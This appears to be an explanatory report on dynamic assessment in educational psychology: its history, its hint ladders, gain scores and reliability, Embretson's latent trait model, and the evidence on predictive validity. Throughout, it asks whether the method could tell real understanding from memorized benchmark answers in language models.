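# Test-Teach-Retest Evaluation of AI Models: Can It Separate Understanding from Memorization?

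## What is test-teach-retest evaluation, and why try it on AI models?

Dynamic assessment is a family of educational tests in which the examiner helps the learner during the test and measures how the learner responds to the help. Psychologists developed it in the twentieth century, mostly for children whose scores on intelligence tests seemed to understate what they could learn. In its best-known format, test-teach-retest, the learner answers some problems alone (the pretest), is taught, and then answers problems alone again (the retest). Language models are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply. People who evaluate them have their own reason to consider the method, because a model can score well on a test when the answers were somewhere in the text it learned from.

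Exams, IQ tests and most AI benchmarks are static tests, in which the examiner scores answers but gives no help or feedback. Static tests are common because everyone faces the same conditions and marking is quick. But two learners can earn the same score for very different reasons.

### Two pupils, one score

Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, each get nine out of ten on a multiple-choice test about percentages. One question asks for the final price after a shop raises an $80 price by 25% and later cuts the new price by 25%. Ana multiplies 80 by 1.25 to get 100, multiplies 100 by 0.75, and marks $75. Ben marks $75 because he remembers it from last year's answer sheet. The examiner only counts correct answers, so even careful marking cannot distinguish Ana from Ben. A longer test would not distinguish them either if the answer sheet also covers the extra questions.

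Ben relied on memorization, which means answering from a stored copy of a specific question or solution. A third pupil, Chloe, also gets the right answer without the method, but less blatantly. She has noticed that when a price goes up and then down, the answer is usually a little below where it started, so she marks the option just under $80. This is pattern matching, which means answering from surface features that usually go with an answer, without using the rule that makes it correct. Chloe never saw the question before, so a search for leaked answer sheets would not reveal that she lacks the method.

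A language model can arrive at a right answer in any of these ways. Researchers call the answer-sheet problem contamination, meaning that a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close copies of them. This can happen because benchmark questions circulate on the public web, often with their solutions, and developers train models on text from the same places. But a model that saw a question in training may still work out the answer, just as Ana might have glanced at the answer sheet and ignored it. Evidence of contamination therefore casts doubt on a score but doesn't show how much of it comes from memorization.

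Changing one number gives a new question, in which the shop raises $80 by 25% and then cuts the new price by 20%, which brings it back to exactly $80. Ana gets this right. Ben marks $75 from memory, and Chloe marks it too. A single new question, with no teaching, is enough to catch both of them, and fresh questions take less work than any kind of dynamic assessment. But they don't show how far Ben and Chloe are from learning the method. Either of them might need only a reminder to work out each change on the current price, or might not know what a percentage is.

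In a test-teach-retest procedure, an examiner would explain the point and then give each pupil another problem to solve alone, about a town of 2,000 people that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10%. This problem is an isomorph of the shop question, meaning that it has the same underlying structure but different surface details. The gain score is the retest score minus the pretest score. Transfer is applying the lesson to problems that differ from the taught ones. It is called near transfer if they differ slightly and far transfer if they differ greatly.

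Ana had almost no room to improve, so her gain score looks like that of a pupil who was baffled by the lesson. To find out more about her, the examiner has to teach her something she does not know yet, for instance that this shop calculates every change on the original price. Under that rule, the rise and the cut are $20 each, and the item costs $80 again. A pupil who applies the new rule could not have got the answer from last year's answer sheet. In this report, robust understanding means that a pupil or model can use a rule correctly despite changes to the wording, the numbers, the context and the rule itself.

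The other main format, graduated prompts, has no separate lesson. The examiner gives hints in a fixed order, from vague to explicit, until the learner succeeds, and records how many the learner needed. The ordered set of hints for one problem is called a hint ladder. For the shop question, the ladder might start with "read the second half again", then go to "25% of what?", and then to "the price is $100 when the cut comes". A fourth hint, "take 25 away from 100", would be answer leakage, because the learner could then succeed without solving the problem.

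### Teaching a model

An examiner can teach a language model in two ways. The simpler way is to put the lesson, such as an explanation or a worked example, in the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers. Any resulting change in the answers is called in-context learning, and it happens without changing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The other way is to change the weights by training the model further on the lesson, which is called fine-tuning.

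How the model is taught affects what "unaided" means. A lesson in the prompt normally stays there during the retest, so the model is like a pupil who takes the retest with notes open. The lesson has no effect in a new conversation that leaves it out. Fine-tuning allows a retest without the lesson in the prompt, but it requires a way to change the weights, usually takes many examples where a child might need one, and can disturb other abilities.

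A model is a better subject than a child in one respect, because the examiner can return it to exactly the state it was in before the lesson. The examiner can then retest the same model with the lesson, without it, or with a different one.

### From Vygotsky to graduated prompts

The idea of testing a learner with help goes back to Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (Vygotsky, 2017, the date of Stanley Mitchell's English translation), he imagined two children who both test at a mental age of seven. When an adult helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations, one solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as the level of seven and a half. Vygotsky used the term "zone of proximal development" for the problems a learner can solve with help but not alone.

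A second version, in Vygotsky (1934), describes two eight-year-olds. With help, one reaches the standard for age twelve and the other the standard for age nine. Both versions are thought experiments with illustrative ages, but the second is more specific about the help. The examiner might show a solution for the child to imitate, begin one for the child to finish, explain the principle, or pair the child with a more advanced one. Testers of the time did not count a correct solution toward mental age if the child had been asked even one leading question. Vygotsky compared them to a gardener who judges an orchard only by its ripe fruit. An IQ score covered only abilities that had already matured, and he wanted to find those that were still maturing because he thought teaching worked best on them.

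The testers made their rule because they held that a person can imitate a solution mechanically, so a copied solution is no evidence about the copier's mind. Vygotsky replied with Wolfgang Köhler's experiments on apes, which could imitate intelligent actions only when those actions lay within the range of what they could do independently. But by imitation he meant only "sensible imitation based on understanding", and he set the automatic kind aside. That restriction seems fair for a child, because a psychologist in the room can probably tell when the child is parroting. Applied to a language model, it assumes that the model understands what it imitates, which is the point in dispute. A system trained to continue text may fluently reproduce the form of a demonstration whether or not it has learned the rule behind it.

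Reuven Feuerstein, a Romanian-born Israeli psychologist, came to assisted testing through his work with immigrant children. He taught child survivors of the Holocaust in the 1940s, and in the 1950s he studied children from Morocco who were about to enter Israeli schools and institutions. The Moroccan children did poorly on IQ tests but better when Feuerstein interviewed them himself. He wanted to know how far a child's thinking could change with the right adult guidance, a property he called structural cognitive modifiability, but IQ tests measured only the child's present level. He also thought a low score could come either from a child who had missed such guidance altogether or from one who had learned well from adults in the home culture but was now in unfamiliar surroundings. He expected the second child to have good learning potential.

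In the United States, Milton Budoff developed a standard group procedure based on the same suspicion. Budoff, Corman and Gimon (1976), in *An Educational Test of Learning Potential Assessment with Spanish-Speaking Youth*, defined intelligence as the ability to learn and profit from appropriate experience. They argued that children from poor or minority families often have little experience with test puzzles, expect to fail, and are less likely to find a strategy unprompted. They wanted a measure of reasoning that did not penalise children for any of this.

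They tested children on Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the child picks the piece that completes a pattern, then gave them a 45-minute lesson on other puzzles of the same types and tested them again. The lesson began with familiar pictures, such as an American flag with a piece missing. The children had to draw the missing part before looking at the choices, because many could work out one attribute of the piece but forgot it while working out the second.

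In an earlier study of 188 Spanish-speaking children, Budoff and colleagues found that the average score rose from the 25th percentile for the children's age before training to the 67th after it. Some of that rise may come from taking the puzzles twice, a problem for any test-teach-retest design. Even so, the first score seems a poor measure of what these children could do. The scores after training had no significant correlation with verbal IQ, which suggests that they reflected something other than command of language.

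Jürgen Guthke's Lerntest (German for "learning test") kept the same three stages but added structure to the middle one. According to lecture slides from Temple University, the pretest was meant to familiarize learners with the problems. During training, a learner who failed a harder class of problem went back to an easier class, and received hints only after failing again. Guthke used the score after training to measure learning potential, whereas an IQ test would have stopped at the first attempt. In *Wygotskis Postulat von der "Diagnostik der Zone der nächsten Entwicklung"*, Guthke and Beckmann (1996) treated modern learning tests as a way to put Vygotsky's zone of proximal development into practice.

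The American psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown developed graduated prompts and presented the approach with its first data in *Dynamic assessment* (Campione and Brown, 1985). They wanted to know how much help a child needs to learn a rule, and how much more the child needs to apply it to new problems. An IQ test measures neither because it gives no hints. Counting hints is an imperfect way to measure help, since one hint may help as much as several others.

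### From low scores to high ones

Doerfler, Golke and Artelt find that the approaches, despite their different names, share the purpose of assessing learning potential. Feuerstein and Budoff in particular were both looking for ability that a low score failed to show. With AI models, the worry is usually that a high score overstates ability.

When a child's score rises after a short lesson, the rise is evidence that the low score was misleading. A model whose score is already high because of contamination has no room to improve, so the evaluator has to find or make a task that the model fails, as the examiner did with Ana, before its response to teaching can be informative. The method's success with immigrant children in the 1950s, or with Spanish-speaking pupils in the 1970s, therefore does not guarantee that it will work on a benchmark that has been widely discussed online.

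The case for trying the method on models anyway rests on three claims. The first is that a model's response to help can be measured. The same help should produce roughly the same improvement when the evaluator repeats the test, and the improvement should come from the content of the help rather than from a second attempt or a longer prompt. The natural control is a placebo hint, which matches the real hint in length and tone but contains no useful information.

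Even a good measurement is not enough to support the next claim, that the response reveals understanding. A model might improve because it has learned the rule, or because it has copied the layout of a worked example and filled in new numbers. A hint can also help someone remember an answer. If someone reminds Ben that the shop question was on last year's sheet, his score may go up even though he has learned nothing about percentages. A hint worded like a stored solution could have the same effect on a model.

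The last claim, that the method reduces the effects of contamination, is plausible because a freshly invented rule is much less likely to be in the training data than an old benchmark question. But this claim can go partly wrong in more ways than the others. The pretest may still consist of contaminated questions. The lesson may be standard textbook material that the model met many times in training, in which case the evaluator is recording a reminder as learning. And if an evaluator publishes a hint ladder, the hints and the answers at the end of it could enter the next model's training data.

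## How do human versions grade hints and score learning?

An examiner measuring how someone responds to help has to decide how freely to give it and what to record. Psychologists have settled on four main formats, which Poehner (2008), in *Prevailing Models of Dynamic Assessment*, divides by how much freedom the examiner has. In "interventionist" formats the examiner follows a script, and in "interactionist" ones the examiner responds to whatever difficulty comes up. A script makes learners' scores comparable, but it contains only the help its author anticipated.

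### Scripted lessons and scripted hints

Test-teach-retest with a standard lesson is the simplest scripted format. It produces two scores per learner, which Budoff used to sort learners into three groups: high scorers, who did well from the start; gainers, who improved after the lesson; and nongainers, who did poorly both times. Two learners with the same pretest score could end up in different groups.

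The weak point is the label "nongainer", which strictly means only that this particular lesson did not help the child. A child who fails the retest may be unable to learn the rule or may have needed a different explanation, and the examiner can't tell which after a single fixed lesson. Poehner notes that Budoff's team did not study how gains depended on the kind of teaching.

Guthke's language-aptitude test is a good example of graduated prompts. It pairs rows of geometric figures with words from an invented language, so nobody can have learned the words before the test. The learner has to supply the missing words for the last row. After the first wrong answer, the examiner only asks the learner to think again. After the second, the examiner asks the learner to consider which rows matter most, and after the third, points out rows three and four. After the fourth, the examiner tells the learner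 to compare the positions of the figures and of the words in those rows. If that fails too, the examiner gives the answer and explains it. The problems get harder, but the five steps stay the same.

Guthke's examiners record the number of hints and the time taken. They also write a profile of the learner's errors and the kinds of help that worked. In one variation, they ask the learner to state the rule after every correct answer, to catch lucky guesses. An early version of the test offered only one hint ("think properly once again") and then the solution, so examiners had far less to record.

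A ladder of hints can give a misleading score when a learner is stuck for a reason its author did not foresee. Suppose a child understands the pattern but has mixed up two of the invented words. Hints about which rows to compare won't help, so the child uses most of the hints and scores much like a child who saw no pattern.

Some tests grade whole lessons instead of single hints. *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development* (Dixon, Oxley and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which children learn to read made-up words such as "vop", "vope" and "vopping". Before moving on to the next type of word, a child has to correctly read five out of six words that were not in the lesson, so memorizing the examiner's examples is not enough to pass. If the child fails, the examiner teaches the same skill again more explicitly.

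### Asking the learner to talk

Jerry Carlson and Karl Heinz Wiedl developed testing-the-limits, in which the examiner changes how the test is given instead of adding a separate lesson. The examiner interrupts with standard hints and asks the learner to talk. Some requests, such as asking the learner to reason aloud, only reveal the learner's thinking. Others, such as asking why the chosen answer is correct and the other options are wrong, are meant to change it. Carlson and Wiedl ask about both right and wrong answers because they care more about how a learner reached an answer than about whether it was correct.

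The record contains scores, an error profile and the learner's explanations, which take skill to interpret. The format also makes it harder to tell what the learner can do alone, since having to justify an answer is a form of help. Researchers therefore compare the results with those from the same test given in the ordinary way. They have repeatedly found that learners with low scores on ordinary tests improve more from talking than high scorers do. Poehner suggests that high scorers have already internalized the reasoning and gain nothing by saying it aloud. But high scorers also have less room to improve, which would produce the same pattern.

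### Feuerstein's free teaching

Feuerstein gave the examiner the most freedom. In what he called mediated learning experience, the examiner works through a task with the child, offers as many kinds of help as possible, and adapts to the child's responses. Feuerstein and colleagues listed eleven features that distinguish this from ordinary adult-child interaction. The most basic is that the adult deliberately selects and interprets things for the child. The examiner records how much the child changed and what help it took, so the result is closer to a case description than a score.

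This format is the most likely to find help that works, including help for a difficulty nobody expected. But two examiners may teach the same child quite differently, and then nobody can compare their results. Budoff objected that it is hard to separate the tester's contribution from what the student "actually understands and can apply". An examiner who keeps rephrasing a question until the child answers may have done most of the reasoning.

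Poehner uses Vygotsky's ideas to defend Feuerstein. He argues that if abilities develop through interaction with other people, it makes little sense to subtract the other person's contribution, and it may even be unethical to withhold help that would benefit a child. That seems right when the goal is to teach the child, but it doesn't answer Budoff when the goal is to find out what the learner can now do alone. *Validation and normative data for a new dynamic instrument evaluating phonological processing* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating test-teach-retest as the model for research and flexible teaching as the model for clinical work.

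### A hint ladder written out

Suppose the problem is to find the missing number in this series:

2, 20, 4, 17, 6, 14, 8, ?

The series is really two series with their numbers alternating. One goes up by 2 and the other goes down by 3, so the answer is 11. A ladder for it could look like this:

| Step | What the examiner says | What the learner still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "That isn't right. Look at the whole row again." | Everything |
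| 2 | "Do all the numbers follow one pattern, or could there be two?" | Find the two patterns and continue the right one |
| 3 | "Start at the second number and read every other one." | See how these numbers change |
| 4 | "Those numbers are 20, 17 and 14. How much do they drop each time?" | Two subtractions |
| 5 | "They drop by 3 each time. What comes after 14?" | One subtraction |
| 6 | "Two rows are mixed together. 2, 4, 6, 8 goes up by 2, and 20, 17, 14 goes down by 3. The gap is in the falling row, so the answer is 14 − 3 = 11." | Nothing |

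The steps differ in how much they reveal. For a child who was looking for a single pattern, step 2 gives away the main idea, while step 4 adds little to step 3. By step 5 the hints clearly leak the answer, because any child who can subtract will get it, so an examiner who counts success there as solving the series is testing subtraction.

After step 6 the examiner can present an isomorph, such as 5, 40, 10, 36, 15, 32, 20, ?. If the child finds 28 without help, the child learned something reusable from the demonstration. If the child answers 11, they have copied the previous answer.

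*Progression and individual differences in children's series completion after dynamic testing* (Touw, Vogelaar and colleagues, 2019) used a shorter ladder of this kind with 164 Dutch second-graders. The children saw a row of six boxes containing shapes and had to build the contents of the seventh. From box to box the shapes could change in form, colour, size, number and position, and each change repeated at its own interval. A tablet gave the hints. The first asked what the child had to do to complete the row, and the second told the child to look at what changed and what did not. The third pointed out the changing features, and the fourth showed which parts of the child's answer were wrong. If the child failed again, the tablet displayed the solution.

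Touw and colleagues combined the formats by using this ladder in a test-teach-retest design. Children took an unaided pretest of 18 problems, had two training sessions of six problems each with hints, and then took an unaided retest of 18 new problems with the same structure. A control group spent about as much time with the tester but did mazes and dot-to-dot puzzles instead of the training, as the equivalent of a placebo hint.

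### What the scores measure

The usual score for graduated prompts is the number of hints a learner needs before reaching a set standard, such as solving two problems in a row with no help. A low number means efficient learning. It is better to report the sequence of hints as well as the total, because children who learn in different ways can have the same total. One child might need 6, 3, 1, 0 and 0 hints on successive problems, and another 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. Both totals are 10, but the first child did most of their learning from one demonstration, while the second improved gradually.

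Hints needed and points gained can also suggest different conclusions about how well learners respond to help. *Learning Potential as a Dynamic Component of Academic Intelligence* (2026) reports on 23 learners of English who took two reading tests with and without prompts. Prompts raised the mean score from 45 to 47 on the easier test and from 30 to 41 on the harder one. But as the learners went on, they needed more explicit prompts on the harder test and less explicit ones on the easier test. The gain may have been larger on the harder test simply because there was more room for help to raise the score.

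In test-teach-retest, an alternative to the gain score is the retest score adjusted for the pretest. The examiner uses the whole group's results to predict each learner's retest score from the pretest score, and then subtracts the prediction from the actual score:

adjusted score = retest score − [mean retest score + b × (pretest score − mean pretest score)]

Here b is the slope of the line that best predicts retest scores from pretest scores. Suppose the group averages 10 on the pretest and 13 on the retest, and b is 0.75. The predicted retest score for a learner who scored 4 on the pretest is then 8.5. If that learner actually scores 11, the adjusted score is +2.5, the number of points above the prediction. Adjusted scores allow a fairer comparison between learners who started at different levels, but they can't be used to tell whether the group as a whole learned, because they always average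 zero. Half the learners might have positive adjusted scores even if the lesson taught nobody anything.

Touw and colleagues also scored the children's explanations by sorting them into 13 categories. The best explanations named every feature that changed. Trained children gave more of these after training, and their share of correct answers rose from 43% to 59%. Still, only two of the 77 trained children with usable recordings regularly gave complete explanations. Most of the children may have got better at the puzzles without fully grasping the rules, but the researchers suggest simpler reasons for the incomplete explanations. They never told the children to name every change, and children of seven or eight are often poor at describing how they solved something.

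### Transfer in the experiments of Campione, Brown and Ferrara

None of these scores measures how well a learner can apply a rule to different kinds of problems. Campione and Brown, working with Roberta Ferrara, measured this by continuing to count hints after the learner had mastered the original problems. In Poehner's description, a child first worked with hints until they could solve new examples of the same kind alone. The child then moved on to near transfer problems, which combined the same rules in new ways, far transfer problems, which also required a new, related rule, and "very far" problems, which were more complex still.

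For the alternating number series, a near transfer problem could be 40, 20, 35, 17, 30, 14, 25, ?, where both rows go down and the answer is again 11. A far transfer problem could be 20, 3, 17, 6, 14, 12, 11, ?, where one row doubles and the answer is 24. A child who has learned only "one row goes up by adding, the other goes down" will need help with the doubling. A child who needs only a reminder to look for two rows is further along than one who needs the whole explanation again, but a pass-or-fail transfer test would give both the same mark.

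In *Breakdowns in flexible use of information* (1985), Campione, Brown, Ferrara and two colleagues taught matrix puzzles to children with mild intellectual disability and to children of the same mental age without it. The two groups needed similar amounts of help to learn the rules, but the children with intellectual disability needed more help to use them on changed problems. An examiner who stopped once the children could solve the original puzzles would have concluded that both groups had learned equally well.

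Because the children were matched on mental age, those with intellectual disability were older. They probably also differed from the others in schooling and in their experience of failure, so the experiment doesn't prove that intelligence alone caused the difference in transfer. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that children who learn a rule equally fast can differ in how well they apply it elsewhere.

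Ferrara, Brown and Campione followed this with letter-series problems in 1986 and found that children with higher IQs tended to need fewer hints, both to learn the rules and to transfer them. The researchers could rate each child separately on speed of learning and breadth of transfer, which can differ because a child can learn quickly but transfer little.

They also asked whether hint counts add anything to an ordinary ability score. In work reported by Campione and Brown, children's gains from pretest to retest correlated 0.45 with a static measure of ability and 0.60 with the dynamic score. Squaring these correlations shows that the static measure accounts for about 20% of the variation in gains and the dynamic score for about 36%. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, because the hints and the gains came from the same kind of task, whereas a general ability test covers much else.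 Predicting gains on similar puzzles is also easier than predicting results at school.

### Why gain scores mislead

Several things besides learning affect a gain score. The simplest is the test's maximum score, which left Ana almost no room to improve. A gain of 4 points may also reflect a different amount of learning at the bottom of the scale, where the easy problems are, than near the top.

Practice can raise the retest score even without teaching, so an untaught control group is needed to measure its effect. In the study by Touw and colleagues, the control group went from 42% to 44% correct, so practice explains only about 2 points of the trained group's 16-point gain.

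Another distortion is regression to the mean. Any test score is partly luck, and people with very low scores have usually had some bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Suppose two equivalent tests both average 10 points, have the same spread, and correlate 0.75. With no teaching at all, learners who scored 4 on the first will average 5.5 on the second, and learners who scored 16 will average 14.5, so the weakest seem to improve and the strongest seem to get worse. Touw and colleagues found that among trained children, those with lower pretest scores gained the most. The training may have suited them best, but regression to the mean would produce a difference in the same direction.

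The last problem is low reliability. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance, meaning the spread between learners, that reflects real differences and not chance. A reliability of 1 means no chance error, and 0 means nothing else. If pretest and retest scores have equal variances and their chance errors are unrelated, the reliability of the gain is:

r_gain = ((r_xx + r_yy)/2 − r_xy) / (1 − r_xy)

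Here r_xx is the reliability of the pretest, r_yy is the reliability of the retest, and r_xy is the correlation between the two scores. Subtracting the pretest score from the retest score removes most of what they have in common, which is the learner's stable ability. The chance errors do not cancel, because they are different each time, so they make up a larger share of the difference.

If two good tests each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate 0.75 with each other, the reliability of the gain is (0.85 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40. Chance then accounts for 60% of the variation in learners' gains, compared with 15% of the variation in their scores on either test, so it would be unwise to rank individual learners by their gains.

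The formula also shows that gains are more reliable when learners respond differently to the lesson. In Touw and colleagues' control group, which had no teaching between the tests, pretest and retest correlated 0.74, and that correlation is itself an estimate of the tests' reliability. If 0.74 is the reliability of both tests, the control group's gains have a reliability of zero, as one would expect if no child had learned more than another. In the trained group the correlation was only 0.35, and the same calculation gives (0.74 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), or 0.60. Touw and colleagues also estimated reliability from how consistently children performed across the problems within a test. That estimate was about 0.64, which lowers the result for the trained group to about 0.45.

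But a low correlation between pretest and retest may also mean that the lesson changed what the test measures. The pretest might measure the ability to discover a rule, and the retest the ability to apply one. The gain would then be the difference between scores on two separate abilities. Carl Bereiter described this dilemma in 1963, noting that a high correlation makes the gain unreliable, while a low one makes it unclear what the gain measures.

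### Cronbach and Furby's objection, and Embretson's reply

In *How we should measure "change" – or should we?* (1970), Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby argued that gain scores are rarely useful, however one adjusts them, and that researchers who ask about gains should usually ask a different question. To find out whether a lesson works, for example, a researcher can compare the retest scores of taught and untaught learners who started out alike, which doesn't require any individual's gain score to be reliable. This objection doesn't undermine Touw and colleagues' main result, because they assigned children to the two groups at random after pairing them by school and by score on a reasoning test.

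The objection is more serious for dynamic assessment of individuals. Budoff wanted to distinguish gainers from nongainers, so he needed individual gain scores, which Cronbach and Furby distrusted.

Susan Embretson's 1991 paper, *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, describes each learner by an initial ability and one or more "modifiabilities", which represent how much the learner changes from one test to the next. It uses these instead of subtracting raw scores. The model is based on item response theory, which estimates a person's ability and the difficulty of each problem from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Researchers now apply item response theory to language models as well.

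The starting point is the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the learner's ability and the problem's difficulty. For a learner with initial ability θ₁ and a problem of difficulty b, the chance of success on the pretest is:

P(correct on pretest) = exp(θ₁ − b) / (1 + exp(θ₁ − b))

On the retest, Embretson adds the modifiability θ₂:

P(correct on retest) = exp(θ₁ + θ₂ − b) / (1 + exp(θ₁ + θ₂ − b))

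If another lesson and a third test follow, the sum gains a further modifiability term, θ₃, and so on. Embretson calls this a simplex structure, meaning that each test involves everything the earlier tests did plus one new element.

This helps with ceilings. Take two learners who both have a modifiability of 1 and are tested on problems of difficulty 0. One has an initial ability of 0 and goes from 50% correct to 73%. The other has an initial ability of 2 and goes from 88% to 95%. Their raw gains are 23 and 7 percentage points, but in the model both have changed by 1 logit, the unit for the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Wang and Chyi-In, in *Gain Score in Item Response Theory as an Effect Size Measure*, note that researchers can interpret modifiability directly in logits. To combine studies that used different tests, they recommend a standardized version of the average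 modifiability.

Touw and colleagues used Embretson's model and found average gains of 0.27 for trained children and −0.25 for untrained ones. The untrained children's share of correct answers rose slightly, so the negative figure does not mean they got worse. Weighted by group size, the two averages almost cancel out, which suggests that the model measured each gain relative to the average of all 164 children. The meaningful figure is the difference between the groups, about half a logit in favour of training.

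Embretson's model handles the problem of unequal units better than the problem of reliability. Answers to 18 problems per test give limited information about one child, and the model can't add to it. Touw and colleagues used the model to measure change in groups. The model also doesn't fully remove ceilings. If a learner gets every retest problem right, the data show high ability but set no upper limit on it.

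The model also assumes that a lesson makes every problem easier by the same amount for a given learner. A hint about alternating rows breaks that assumption because it helps only with alternating series. Later models relax this assumption. *Measuring individual differences in change with multidimensional Rasch models* proposes five kinds of model in which difficulties can vary between problems and occasions. These also allow scores with more than two levels, so a researcher could score learners by the number of hints they need instead of just right or wrong. Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013) add differences between groups of learners and between areas of a subject, such as number operations and measurement in a mathematics test.

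Even with a perfect model of change, high modifiability means only that the learner answered more problems correctly after the lesson than before. If the lesson contained a shortcut that worked on every retest problem, learners who picked it up would score the same as learners who understood the rule. To tell them apart, the examiner has to choose retest problems on which the shortcut fails.

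## Does dynamic assessment predict learning better than an ordinary test?

Even when the retest problems are well chosen, the score may mean little outside the test. Psychologists usually check this by comparing the score with an outcome that matters, such as how well the child reads a year later. Most of the evidence on dynamic assessment comes from young children learning to read, with less from mathematics and the diagnosis of language disorders.

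"Predicting better" could mean that a dynamic score correlates with later achievement, or that it adds something to the prediction from a static test, which psychologists call incremental validity. Whether the score measures what its name promises, such as learning potential, is a separate question, called construct validity. A test can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Among primary-school children, for example, shoe size correlates with reading because older children have bigger feet and read better. But it adds nothing to the prediction once the examiner knows the child's age, and it doesn't measure reading.

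### Correlations with later reading

Dynamic assessment scores correlate with later achievement. Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2022), in *Concurrent and predictive validity of dynamic assessments of word reading*, pooled 34 studies of children between about four and ten. The tests taught early reading skills, such as picking out the sounds in a word, matching symbols to sounds, and sounding out written words (decoding). Scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with later word reading.

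Ordinary tests do about as well. *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2023) cites the US National Early Literacy Panel's review of nearly 300 studies, in which static kindergarten tests correlated with later reading at 0.50 for letter knowledge, 0.53 for decoding and 0.42 for awareness of sounds. The dynamic tests look slightly better, but different children took the two kinds of test, in different studies. *Dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2024) drew 192 effect sizes from 35 studies and found an average correlation of 0.49 for dynamic tests, which erases their small lead.

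Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs had already found something similar in *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (2008), which covered 24 studies in several school subjects. According to Dixon and colleagues, static and dynamic scores correlated about equally with later achievement, and the dynamic scores were valuable only when researchers combined them with the static ones. The 2008 review is weaker, as Wood and colleagues point out, because it analysed mathematics, reading and general cognition together and grouped bilingual children with children at risk of difficulties.

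Some of the larger effect sizes reported for dynamic assessment measure how much help or teaching changes scores, not how well the assessment predicts later learning. *A Selective Synthesis of the Experimental Literature on Dynamic Assessment* (Swanson and Lussier, 2001) combined 170 effect sizes from 30 studies that measured how much scores changed when examiners gave help. *Dynamic Assessment in L2 Settings* (2025), a meta-analysis of second-language classes, reports an average effect of 1.07 standard deviations for teaching this way. Such an effect can be large without helping to predict which children will read well, as it would be if a lesson raised every child's score by the same large amount.

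In Swanson and Lussier's results, how much a child's score changed seems to have depended more on the test than on the child's ability group. Underachievers' scores changed more than those of average children, and the scores of children with learning disabilities changed less, as one would hope if the change measured hidden potential. But ability group no longer predicted the size of the change once the analysis also accounted for the kind of help and the kind of task. Teaching general strategies changed scores more than coaching did, and scores changed more on visual-spatial tasks than on verbal ones.

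### What a second test adds

If two tests predict equally well, a school might still want to give both if they measure different things. Swanson and Howard (2005), in *Children with Reading Disabilities*, give enough detail to work through an example. They tested 70 children on verbal IQ, word reading and memory. In one memory task, the child heard a sentence containing a street address and had to recall the digits. After an error, the examiner gave hints until they stopped helping. The examiner later repeated the hardest item the child had managed, without hints. Swanson and Howard call the result a maintenance score.

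Verbal IQ correlated 0.56 with reading, and the maintenance score correlated 0.45 with it. Squaring these shows that IQ alone accounts for 31% of the variation in reading, and the maintenance score alone for 20%. The two percentages can't simply be added to make 51%, because IQ and the maintenance score also correlate 0.33 with each other and so partly account for the same variation. The share that both account for together is:

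R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two tests with reading, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. The result is 39%. The dynamic score therefore adds about 8 percentage points to what IQ already predicts, which is its incremental validity. This is less than half of the 20% it accounts for alone.

The exact figure may not hold for an ordinary class, because Swanson and Howard selected the children partly by their reading and IQ scores, to form groups of skilled, poor and disabled readers. But a rough calculation from the pooled results gives a similar answer. It assumes that a static test correlates 0.50 with later reading, a dynamic test correlates 0.49, and the two correlate 0.60 with each other, which is the average Wood and colleagues found for static and dynamic tests of the same skills. The static test alone then accounts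 for 25% of the variation in later reading, and the two tests together account for 31%.

Dixon and colleagues looked for this added share in a systematic review of 18 reading studies published between 1992 and 2020, with a median of 120 children per study. They compared the results without pooling them into one estimate. Among studies that controlled for several static predictors, the dynamic test explained a median of about 5% of the variation in reading.

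Results vary a great deal between studies, largely because the dynamic tests had to improve on different sets of other measures. The largest contribution, 33%, came from a study of 50 teenage learners of English in Iran, in which the dynamic test of word structure had to improve only on a static test of the same skill. In a study of 813 Chilean schoolchildren, similar dynamic tests added 4 to 5% beyond earlier reading scores, but this gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included a test of nonverbal reasoning. The made-up-word test with "vop" and "vope" added just 1% to the prediction of reading comprehension more than a year later. Even that is fairly impressive, because the researchers had already accounted for IQ, vocabulary, attention, listening comprehension, reading fluency and several other measures.

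Dynamic tests also take longer to give, and almost any extra half-hour of testing improves prediction a little, if only because more questions reduce chance error. A fair comparison would use a static battery that takes as long as the dynamic test. The added percentages above don't come from such comparisons.

The advantage also fades with age. Gellert and Elbro followed 160 Danish children from kindergarten and found that a dynamic test of sound awareness added 7% to the prediction of word reading at the end of kindergarten, 3% the following November, and nothing significant by the end of first grade. Wood and colleagues also found weaker correlations at ages eight and nine than at four to seven. A likely reason is that most children score close to zero on static reading tests before they have had reading lessons, so the scores can't distinguish those who will struggle from those who haven't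 started learning. After a year of school, scores spread out and the static test becomes informative. Dynamic assessment seems to help most when the static score reflects what children have been exposed to more than what they can learn.

### Do hint counts predict better than retests?

Wood and colleagues also found that, across their 35 studies, graduated prompts correlated significantly more strongly with word reading than test-teach-retest did. They had expected this because scripted hints leave the examiner less freedom, and because Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs had found that fixed help predicted achievement better than help adapted to the child.

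This doesn't settle which format is better, because Wood and colleagues were comparing different studies, and the studies of each format may have involved different children and skills. Some of the tests in the test-teach-retest group had no pretest, so their score was only the child's performance after a lesson. Graduated prompts may also predict well because, like a good static test, they measure what a child can already do. A child who needs no hints has solved the problem alone, so a hint count contains much of the information in a static score. According to Swanson and Howard, Embretson argued in 1987 that the number of hints merely gives a better estimate of initial ability.

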